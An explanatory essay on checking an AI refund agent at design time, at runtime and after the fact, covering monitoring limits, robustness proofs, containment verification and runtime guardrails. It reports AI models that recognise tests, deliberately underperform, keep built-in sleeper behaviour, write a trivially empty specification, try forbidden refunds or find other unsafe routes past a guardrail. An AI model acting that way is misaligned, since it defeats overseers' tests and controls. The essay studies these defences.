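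A typical service level agreement limits the mean response time. Suppose the limit is 10 seconds and a shop's four responses take 30, 4, 5 and 1 seconds. The mean is exactly 10 seconds, so the shop has kept to the agreement. One slow response is therefore not a violation by itself, but the stored response times for all of September show whether the shop met that month's target.

Whether a live check can show early that an aggregate limit has been broken depends on how the aggregate is calculated, even when the evidence is the same log. The verdict on a monthly mean response time can still change before the month ends. If the first 1,000 responses average 12 seconds and the next 1,000 average 6, the overall mean falls to 9. A daily refund total can only rise, so once it passes the limit of 10,000 dollars, the verdict is final for that day.

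Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) show in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* that what a monitor can determine from several traces depends on the form of the requirement. If every pair of runs must agree on something, two finite traces can refute the requirement, but no number of them can confirm it, because an unobserved run could still violate it. If every run must have some matching run, the monitor often can't detect violations either, because the missing match might be a run that hasn't happened yet.

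Some rules require each run to have a match, with a relation F holding between the two at every step. Monitoring such a rule is provably impossible exactly when every state has some possible partner under F but at least one state is not its own partner. Whatever finite set of traces the monitor has seen, the full set might contain every possible run, in which case every run has a match. Or all the runs might next pass through the same state that isn't its own partner, in which case none has a match.

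Stucki and colleagues get around this limit by giving the monitor information about the program. They apply the idea to data minimization, the principle that a program should collect only data it actually uses. Suppose the refund form asks for a date of birth. A thousand requests in which the date made no difference don't show that it never would. But the monitor can take dates from live requests and use a code analysis tool to check whether any combination of other inputs would make them matter. The tool sometimes can't reach a definite verdict, but any it does reach is sound.

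### A limit of the language

Plain past-time temporal logic can't add numbers, so it can't directly express a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window. But the evidence is finite, so a simple program with a counter can check the limit.

Suppose the agent may wrongly block at most ten of the last 1,000 legitimate requests. This limit can be written without arithmetic because there are finitely many patterns of right and wrong decisions, but a formula that listed every way to get eleven wrong would need about 2 × 10²⁵ clauses. A language with arithmetic avoids this problem, but someone still has to find out which of the shop's blocked requests were legitimate. That often happens days later, so the error rate may be known too late to act on.

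### An incompleteness theorem for AI policies

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour, however much computing power it has. This theorem might seem to limit checks at design time, at runtime and after the fact. Hasan concludes that AI systems should supply a certificate with each output.

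The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

Hasan encodes one interaction as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a formal theory T, a system of axioms and rules. T proves only true statements, and a program can list its proofs one by one. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed share of the strings of that length comply. Some compliant strings must then be complex, because there aren't enough short programs to produce them all.

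The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large n, T can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose T proves such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. Write a program that lists T's proofs until it finds one for a given n, then outputs the x in that proof.
3. This program has a fixed part plus roughly log n bits to store n, so K(x) is at most c + O(log n), where c is a constant.
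4. T proves only true statements, so K(x) is greater than n. For large n, both can't be true.

The proof works, and it closely follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 result on the limits of proving that strings are complex. But it shows only that T can't prove compliance and high complexity together. Hasan's inference that T can't certify every compliant x above some level of complexity does not follow, because it would require T to be unable to prove P(x) alone.

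The shop's 200-dollar limit is a counterexample. A request might contain a million random characters and lead to a refund of 80 dollars. The string is very complex, but proving in T that it complies only requires finding the amount and comparing 80 with 200. The assumption about compliant strings also holds. If the amount takes up eight bits, 201 of its 256 possible values comply, whatever the rest of the request contains. More generally, if a program can always decide whether an output complies, a theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true instance, because a record of the program's steps amounts to a proof.

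Some policies do have the gap that Hasan describes, but for a different reason. Suppose the agent outputs a program, and the policy requires that the program never pay more than 200 dollars on any input. Whether a program meets this requirement is undecidable, so no sound theory of the kind Hasan considers can prove compliance for every program that complies, and even a short program can be one that it fails to prove compliant.

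Certificates would not fill that gap. Under Hasan's definitions, a fixed checker accepts a certificate only if it is a valid proof in T, so no certificate can pass if T has no proof of P(x). If T does have a proof, the fixed verifier could have certified x without a certificate, given enough time to search. A stronger theory would admit more certificates, but it would also be fixed and have its own gaps.

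There are better reasons to ask for certificates, and they don't depend on the theorem. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, as with the factor of 8,051. The agent also needs only one acceptable output that it can prove compliant, rather than a proof for every compliant output. If the checker rejects a proposal, the agent can try another.

Each x in the theorem is a single case, and the proof about the payment module already covers requests of any complexity. This conflicts with Hasan's description of the theorem as a limit on universal verification rather than on certifying single cases.

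### The six pairings

The size of a system and the quality of its records also limit what a check can establish. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification faces severe scaling and specification problems when applied directly to large models. They recommend concentrating proofs on components and interfaces that engineers can specify precisely. At runtime, as *SoK* points out, a monitor can be right about everything in its trace and still miss a failure that the trace leaves out.

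| Pairing | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Can it prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design time, one case** | Whether the agent handled a stored request correctly | How it will handle other requests, or the same one again if its decisions are partly random | Yes, if the shop fixes the fault before launch |
| **Design time, whole system** | By proof, claims about every run of a model of the system, including liveness and non-interference | Whether the model matches reality, or rates that depend on future customers | Yes, before any customer is at risk |
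| **Runtime, one case** | A breach of a safety property as it is about to happen | By observation alone, that something without a deadline will never happen | Yes, if the action must pass the monitor and can wait |
| **Runtime, whole system** | That a running total has reached its limit, or that one run or a pair of runs refutes a universal claim or a hyperproperty | By observation alone, that a universal claim is true; usually, an average before its period ends | Partly: it can block the refund that would exceed a total, but often only later cases can benefit |
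| **Post hoc, one case** | Whether a finished run met its requirement, including "eventually" | Anything that depends on events missing from the log | Not in that case, though the shop can sometimes recover the money |
| **Post hoc, whole system** | Totals, averages and gaps for a finished period, and pairs of runs that break a rule | From the log alone, anything about runs that never happened | Only in later periods |

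## Checks made before deployment

The simplest check before launch is a stored test, such as one of the shop's 500 stored requests. When the agent gets one wrong, staff can study the case, fix the fault and run the same request again. But a stored request can't reply to the agent, so if the agent asks for a photo of the damage and nobody included one, the test can't continue.

A simulated scenario can respond to what the system says. The shop could have a second language model play a customer who claims that a parcel never arrived, but mentions when questioned that the box was dented. Staff would judge the whole conversation as one case.

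One risk of simulation is that the simulator differs from the real thing. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for removing space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a good grasping point and avoiding collisions, and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed. Hardware limits caused problems with some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. A simulated customer could similarly mislead the shop, for instance by behaving more consistently than real people.

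### Proofs about the inputs near one example

A test on one input establishes nothing about the inputs next to it. A local robustness proof covers those too. For a classifier f, a given input x₀ and a distance ε, it establishes that:

for all x, if every component of x is within ε of the same component of x₀, then f(x) = f(x₀)

For a photo, a robustness proof shows that changing each pixel's brightness by up to ε can't change the label the network assigns. The proof covers a vast number of inputs, but they all surround one example, so it is like a much stronger version of a single test. It doesn't establish that the label is right, since the network can give the same wrong answer for all of them.

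A network with two neurons is enough to show how such a proof works. Suppose it scores refund requests from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and approves any request that scores above 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the neurons give 5 and 1, so the score is 4 and the network approves. We want to know whether it still approves when each input can move by up to 1, so that x₁ lies between 2 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 3.

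The crudest method passes ranges through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 3 and 7, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The score is therefore at least 3 − 3 = 0. Because this bound is below 1, the method neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 2, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 4.

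Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The sum is always positive here, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other neuron bends at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never falls below it on this range:

h₂ ≤ 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂) + 0.75

Substituting both into the score gives:

score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.75

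The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 1.5. The network therefore approves every request in the region.

The true minimum is 2, so the line has lost some precision. If the shop's threshold had been 1.8, the verifier could have split the problem at the bend. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the score is exactly 2x₂, which is at least 2. Where x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 3. This method is called branch and bound. It takes a lot of computation in large networks, because the number of combinations can double with every neuron that bends.

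### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best performers in 2026 combined linear bounds with branch and bound. Eleven teams submitted 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within their time limits, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

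Tools have improved on the older problems. One set has 186 problems about 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When researchers first published the set, some problems took days to solve and attempts at others never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the winner settled 20 of the 21 problems about them. Another set contained vision transformers, whose architecture is related to that of language models. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible, so they had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

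The problems closest to the refund agent concern short texts, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The verifier then checks the classifier on a box of inputs that contains the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. This check covers the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of could also fall outside the box.

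Certified accuracy is the share of images in a test set that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. One team trained networks to make such proofs possible. On a standard set of small photos, one network labelled 83.5 per cent correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent when each pixel could change by 2 steps out of 255. Another, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, labelled 57.2 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of images in the first case and 1.3 per cent in the second, so time limits explain only part of these gaps.

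Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once. The worst tool did so 955 times, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. To catch such errors, the organisers include some problems whose answers they already know. They eventually want every claimed proof to come with a certificate.

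Many proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that, because of this rounding, a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid on one machine and invalid on another. The organisers had to use a single software version to get reproducible verdicts.

### Proving what an agent cannot do

A few problems in the competition require a property to hold everywhere in a network's permitted input range, rather than only near one example. Three tools solved all 12 problems in one such set, but the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. Nobody can verify a property across the whole input range of the language model behind the refund agent.

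Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, get around this by proving nothing about the model at all. They verify the agent framework, which is the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions. Applied to the refund agent, their method would have five steps:

1. List the permitted kinds of action, such as looking up an order, paying an amount or refusing.
2. Write the policy as a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the step, the action the model asks for, the event that results and the state afterwards. For the shop, if e is a payment, it must be at most 200 dollars, and the day's total in s′ must be at most 10,000. If the framework rejects an action, e is an event with no effect.
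3. Replace the language model with a procedure that has no code in it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then has to allow for any action of the permitted kinds, including a request to pay a billion dollars. Verification researchers call this "havoc".
4. Prove that a simple, abstract description of the framework meets the policy at every step, whatever action arrives.
5. Prove that a detailed model of the framework refines the abstract one. The two must start in matching states, every detailed step must match an abstract step with the same action, and whenever the abstract step is safe, the detailed one must be too.

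By induction, every step of every run then meets the policy. The proof holds even if the model is careless, under an attacker's control or trying to get round the rules.

The daily limit fits this method because the state can include a running total, and a framework can always keep that total down by refusing a payment. The approval gap fits less well because refusing a payment may widen the gap between groups.

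Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python. They tried this in four runs on two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents before answering. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the framework.

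Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, which led to a failure that verification missed. Moon and Varshney compared runs in which the model writing the safety property could see the framework's code with runs in which it couldn't. For the document-retrieval agent, the template for the property didn't match what the agent did. The model that could see the code detected the mismatch and left one field of the template empty, so the rule about that field held trivially. The proof passed Dafny and three extra checks meant to catch weak specifications. The equivalent for the shop would be a proof that every payment on a list is at most 200 dollars, when the framework never adds payments to the list.

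The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to affect the world. Moon and Varshney exclude from it direct Python calls and network access that bypass the framework, as well as timing, hardware faults and side channels (unintended ways of passing information). They also exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because the policy covers the agent's actions, not the meaning of its words. The refund agent could falsely tell a customer that the law gives them no right to a refund and then choose the permitted action "refuse".

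Moon and Varshney class their guarantee as universal and those of tests and training methods as weaker. That ranking is fair for questions such as whether the agent can pay more than 200 dollars, but it means little for questions the method can't address, such as whether the agent is honest. The guarantee also depends on a narrow interface, because almost nothing useful could be proved if one permitted action were "run any command".

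### Two smaller proofs about a safety kernel

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) also place the control outside the model. Their company's kernel is a separate program that must authorise each consequential action. It should "fail closed", meaning that if the agent can't reach the kernel, the action doesn't happen. They support this with two proofs.

One uses Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical formulas. It concerns a simplified model of the gate between the agent and its actions, and the claim is that in every state:

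if the gate passes and its configuration is fail-closed, then the kernel allowed the action and no transport error occurred

Z3 searched for a state that breaks the claim and showed that none exists. A second query confirmed that the model can represent a gate that fails open, so the first result isn't just a consequence of the model leaving that possibility out.

The simplified model might still differ from the real code, so Dobrin and Chmiel used Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs directly, on one function from the production code. The function belongs to a circuit breaker, which stops calls to the kernel after repeated failures, waits, and then lets one trial call through. Its inputs are the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the waiting period is over, and whether a trial call is already under way. Kani confirmed that the function refuses the call in the four of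 the 12 possible combinations where it should.

The function has only 12 possible inputs, so an ordinary test can establish what Kani proves, and Dobrin and Chmiel include one that tries them all. Unlike Z3's result, Kani's applies to code that actually runs. But the function only determines whether to attempt a call to the kernel, so the proof doesn't show that the kernel then gives the right answer. Other code works out two of the function's three inputs from a clock and a lock, and a mistake there could make the function permit a call it should refuse. Dobrin and Chmiel say that the two proofs together establish the paper's central safety claim, which seems too strong.

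The PocketFlow proof covers more because it applies to sequences of actions of any length and to the state they build up. But Moon and Varshney have to trust Dafny's translation into Python, whereas Kani examined the kernel's own source code.

### What a clean test run says about the failure rate

Neither kind of proof shows how often the shop's agent will wrongly refuse a refund. The usual evidence for that rate is a set of tests.

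Suppose the agent fails in a share p of cases. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.

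If the shop ran 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate would be about 0.1 per cent. An agent that failed that often would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20, and would make about 100 mistakes over 100,000 requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the shop would need to run three million tests without a failure.

The formula is valid only if the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are 300 requests, each worded ten ways, and the agent treats all ten alike, the shop has only 300 independent results and the limit rises to 1 per cent.

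It also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this explicit by defining the failure rate in terms of an operational profile, which gives the probability O(x) that each input x comes up in use:

failure rate = the sum of O(x) over all inputs x that the system gets wrong

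The failure rate can therefore change even if the system doesn't. Suppose the agent mishandles every order that arrives in two parcels and handles all others correctly. If one order in 10,000 arrives in two parcels when the shop collects its 3,000 tests, there is about a three in four chance that the tests include no such order. If the shop then opens a second warehouse and one order in 50 arrives in two parcels, the failure rate rises to 2 per cent.

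When Dobrin and Chmiel moved their kernel from Python to Rust, the two versions gave matching output on all 1,000 generated requests. After deployment, the first full daily comparison on the live service found nine differences that an earlier, sampled check had missed.

The formula is even less useful against an attacker. Dobrin and Chmiel also set a self-modifying AI system against a copy of their production set-up, and the kernel blocked all 704 of its attempts to change safety-critical parts. Putting 704 into the formula gives a limit of about 0.4 per cent. But attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and one who finds a method that works can use it every time. Dobrin and Chmiel describe the result as evidence about the kinds of attack they tried, not as proof that no others would work.

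### Systems that recognise a test

The calculation also depends on the system behaving the same way in tests and in real use. That is normally safe to assume for a payment module, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an order number like 12345 or a customer who writes unusually neat sentences.

Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those, while in all other cases it fails at rate p. The limit on p after n clean tests is then about:

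3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the agent recognises nine tests in ten, 3,000 clean tests give a limit of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, they give no limit. The shop can't tell from the test results what share of the tests the agent recognises, so it can't simply correct for this.

There is some evidence that models can behave differently in tests. Dobrin and Chmiel cite a 2024 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that frontier models deliberately underperformed on evaluations when this helped them towards a goal. Moon and Varshney cite 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models that kept their harmful behaviour through standard safety training by telling training apart from deployment. The researchers had built in this behaviour deliberately, so their result concerns whether training can remove it rather than how often it arises by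 itself. Neither finding gives a value of r for an ordinary test such as the shop's.

A model that behaves well only in tests makes the refund agent look safer than it is. A model that deliberately does badly in a test of dangerous skills also looks safer than it is, so a low score may not mean that the model lacks those skills. A proof that allows for any action the model might take avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour.

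### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about an agent's framework don't cover the effects of its actions on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes checking those effects too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the proposal in three parts. A world model describes what each of the AI's outputs would cause. A safety specification describes what must or must not happen. A verifier uses the world model to check each output against the specification before the output takes effect.

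Suppose the shop wants to stop refunds to customers who keep the goods. The payment module can require a courier's scan of the returned parcel, but a scan can be wrong, so the shop needs a world model that includes the courier. If the model limits false scans to at most 1 per cent of requests, the verifier can prove that at most 1 per cent of requests lead to a refund for goods the customer kept. If the courier gets careless and the true figure rises to 3 per cent, the proof is still valid for the model, but the 1 per cent limit no longer holds for the shop.

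Andrew Dickson, whom the reply quotes at length, objects that such guarantees apply only to simplified and uncertain models. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that it would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He also argues that a useful model would need complete data about its starting conditions, and that any guarantees would last only for short periods.

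The reply accepts that the guarantees are about models, but argues that a model can be incomplete and still be safe to rely on. The model should be a "sound overapproximation", which means that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature or using exact data about how the system started. The reply also argues that certainty and estimates are not the only options, because one can prove an upper limit on a probability, as in the courier example.

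To keep the verified period short, the reply suggests running a system for a fixed time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Alternatively, the verifier could check only that a simpler backup system could recover from any state the AI could reach in its next few steps. For refunds, the backup could be a queue for human staff. This backup approach works less well when an action is hard to undo.

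Soundness is easy to achieve if the model allows for almost anything, but then the verifier can prove very little. It is harder to find a model narrow enough to be useful and still be sure that it leaves nothing out. The reply's physical example does not fully meet this standard. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, using three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the approximation has no certified error bound, as the reply acknowledges. The reply relies instead on a monitor that could detect when real data departed from the model and switch to a backup.

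The reply argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, and it predicts that AI will make the modelling much faster. The PocketFlow work partly supports that prediction, since language models wrote its specifications and proofs. But those proofs needed no model of customers, couriers or parcels, and one of the specifications still turned out to be partly empty.

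## Checks made while the system runs

The PocketFlow proof was about a runtime gate, which is software that reads each action the model outputs and either carries it out or rejects it. Most runtime gates have no such proof, but they can still stop a bad refund before the money is sent.

### How a gate handles one refund

A gate for the refund agent works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, such as a payment of 80 dollars on order 5512. No money has moved yet.
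2. The checker reads the proposal and any other facts the rule needs, such as the order record and the day's total so far.
3. The rule gives a verdict.
4. The gate runs the action, changes it and then runs it, blocks it, or holds it for a person. The agent receives the result and continues from there.

In plain pseudocode, the shop's rule could look like this:

```
when the agent proposes pay(order, amount, method):
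    record = read order from the shop's database
    if record is missing or belongs to someone else:  BLOCK
    if amount is not a positive number of dollars:    BLOCK
    if amount > 200:                                  BLOCK
    if paid_today + amount > 10,000:                  BLOCK
    if amount > record.price:                         HOLD for a person
    if method is not record.payment_method:           CHANGE it to record.payment_method
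    RUN the payment and add amount to paid_today
```

The checker goes through the lines in order and stops at the first BLOCK or HOLD. It takes the price from the database because a customer could falsely convince the agent that an order cost 190 dollars, and a check that relied on the agent would use that false price. The amount must be positive because a refund of minus 5,000 dollars would pass the 200-dollar test and allow 5,000 dollars of extra refunds that day. If a member of staff approves a held refund, the gate should test both limits again, since other payments may have used up the daily limit in the meantime.

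### Four published systems

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or ask the language model to reconsider.

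In one test, a coding agent was given 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program 422 times. Hand-written rules flagged 333 of those programs. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent hadn't written the bug that the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, they flagged about 91 per cent of the programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

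A language model can write AgentSpec rules too, but they tend to be crude. One model-written rule for a household robot banned pouring, so the robot couldn't water the plants. Another made a car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model write the rules, but adds a proof. The model turns a request in ordinary language into a Python function and a contract for that function, and a validation step raises any ambiguities with the user. The system then tests the function and uses a program verifier to prove that it meets the contract.

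While the agent runs, however, a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's messages and data, and the proof doesn't cover that step. If the model reads "1,900 dollars" as 190, the function will approve the wrong number even though it works as proven. The experiments also leave the value of the proof unclear, because the researchers added the stages one at a time and successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the proof stage.

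Agent-C is meant for rules about the order of actions. In Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a developer can require that the agent identify a customer before opening an order, and that the order belong to that customer. The system translates the rules into logic and asks Z3, the solver in the safety-kernel work, about each proposed call. If τ is the trace so far and a is the proposed call, the test is:

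allow a if some continuation of τ followed by a satisfies every rule

If the solver can't confirm that such a continuation exists, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. Agent-C can have an open-weight model go back to the function name and generate a different call from there, but it has to resend the whole prompt to a model accessed through a company's web service.

One of the Agent-C test cases closely resembles the refund agent example. A customer who paid by credit card wants the refund sent to a PayPal account and threatens to complain. The written policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and still tried to send the refund to the PayPal account. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and transferred the customer to a person.

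Agent-C can't force an action to happen. If the rules require the agent to close every dispute and it tries to finish with one open, the session ends with an error, and the dispute stays open.

These three systems check the next action against what has already happened. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely the run is to reach an unsafe state. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts that define the agent's state, and label some states unsafe. A program then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

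Suppose that after a customer disputes a refusal, the agent reopens the decision in 10 per cent of past runs, and that 30 per cent of reopened decisions end in an improper refund. After the dispute, the chance of staying safe is:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97

Once the agent reopens the decision, the chance of a good outcome falls to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene at that point, before the agent had proposed any payment. It would also interrupt the 70 per cent of reopened decisions that would have ended well.

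| | AgentSpec | VeriGuard | Agent-C | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form of the rules** | Trigger, check, enforcement | Python function with a proved contract | Logic about the order of actions and the tools' records | Unsafe states, plus probabilities learned from past runs |
| **Who writes them** | Experts or a language model | A language model, with a user to settle ambiguities | Developers, or a language model that translates a written policy | Experts choose the states; a program learns the probabilities |
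| **Does it look ahead?** | No | No | Only to ask whether the rules can still be met | Yes |
| **Test set** | 750 coding instructions, household tasks, 8 driving scenarios | Attacks on agents in ten fields; two sets of access rules | 165 customer-service tasks and 34 hostile ones | Household tasks, 7 driving scenarios |
| **Violations prevented** | About 91% of risky programs; all household hazards and driving violations | All attacks; 99–100% of forbidden web actions | All | 65% of unsafe household behaviour with warnings, 94% with halting |
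| **Effect on legitimate tasks** | Safe household tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 57–85% completed under attack, against 62–100% with no attack | Completion within the rules rose, for example from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5 | With warnings, kept 80.4% of the tasks completed before |
| **Delay** | 1–3 milliseconds per check, plus any wait for a person or model | One language-model call per check | One solver query per call, plus repeated attempts | Under 50 milliseconds for household tasks, about 100 for driving |

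The systems faced different tests, so their scores in the table can't be used to rank them. However, Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec on their own benchmark with the same policies. Open-weight models complied with the policies in 38 per cent of cases without a guardrail, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. But they chose a benchmark whose policies depend heavily on order records, which Agent-C was designed to read.

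The solver blocks any call that breaks the encoded policies, so a compliance score of 100 per cent mainly shows that the team encoded the benchmark's policies correctly. The completion figures are more informative, because a gate that blocked every call would also score 100 per cent on compliance.

### What happens after a refusal

Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation, using the same model and the same attacks. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no tasks completed. The agent completed 38 per cent of its tasks when the offending action was blocked, and 45 per cent when only the suspicious tool call within that action was blocked. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan let it complete 62 per cent, but 12 per cent of attacks succeeded because the agent could ignore the warning. Blocking the call and asking for a new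 plan worked best, stopping every attack and letting the agent complete 63 per cent of its tasks.

If the refund agent receives only the error "payment failed", it may keep trying the same payment. With a message that the order allows refunds only to the original card, it can send the refund to that card instead.

When a guardrail blocks an action, the agent's new plan can break the rules in a different way. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study on τ-bench, the benchmark Agent-C used, in which a guardrail blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the verifier tax and notes that the evidence comes from one study. Agent-C's results suggest that the tax isn't inevitable. Its rules covered the alternative routes, and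 agents completed more tasks within the rules with Agent-C than without it. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task completed by breaking a rule.

### Fixed rules and checks by another model

A fixed rule always gives the same verdict for the same facts. Engineers can read it, test it and sometimes prove properties of it. But some requirements can't be written as a fixed rule, such as whether a photo shows the damage a customer describes. For those, the shop could use a second language model to judge each proposal.

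The shop then needs to know how often the second model misses improper refunds and how often it blocks proper ones. Suppose 1 per cent of proposed refunds are improper, and the model blocks 99 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the proper ones. In 10,000 proposals, it blocks 99 of the 100 improper refunds and 198 of the 9,900 proper ones. Two thirds of its blocks are mistakes, even though both error rates look low.

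To measure these rates, staff must examine some of the refunds the model allowed as well as those it blocked. If they check only blocked refunds, they will find false alarms but no misses. They also need many examples of improper refunds. A model that catches 99 out of 100 improper refunds in a test could still have a miss rate of up to 4.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

VeriGuard's experiments included a plain guardrail of this kind, which asked a language model whether an action complied with the policy. Both the plain guardrail and VeriGuard stopped every attack. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent's model, the agent completed only 68 per cent of its tasks with the plain guardrail, against 85 per cent with VeriGuard. Most of the gap came from attacks hidden in the material the agent read, where the plain guardrail seems to have blocked much of the legitimate work along with the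 attack.

Checks by another model also take more computing than fixed rules. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", for example, look for policy violations in a model's output. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the extra computing these classifiers need from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. It now runs a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

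Some invented figures show why this saves so much. If a light check adds 0.5 per cent to the computing bill and sends 2 per cent of traffic to a full check that costs 23 per cent, the total is:

0.5 + 0.02 × 23 = 0.96 per cent

Using the light check to decide which requests get the full one saves computing but can reduce accuracy, because anything the light check misses never reaches the full check. If the light check flags 95 per cent of improper refunds and the full check catches 99 per cent of those, together they catch 94 per cent. Anthropic's figure measures computing rather than waiting time, so a customer whose request goes to the full check might still notice a delay.

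### Running totals, drift and fairness

The daily refund limit is the easiest system-level requirement to enforce at runtime, since the gate needs only the running total. But once the total nears 10,000 dollars, the gate may block a customer who deserves a refund but asks late in the day. An alert at 8,000 dollars would give staff time to check whether the day's refunds were unusual before the gate started blocking them.

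Other system-level checks can't work by blocking the next action, because they look for a change in the pattern of many cases. Drift detection compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the requests the shop used in testing. Suppose 60 per cent of the test requests concerned damage, 30 per cent late delivery and 10 per cent other problems, while this week's shares are 40, 30 and 30. One common measure of drift is half the sum of the differences:

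½ × (20 + 0 + 20) = 20 percentage points

If the shop had set its threshold at 10 points, this would raise an alarm.

The detector has to monitor a feature that the change affects. After the shop's second warehouse made two-parcel orders common, monitoring the number of parcels per order would reveal the change within a few hundred requests, but monitoring the reasons for the requests might not reveal it at all.

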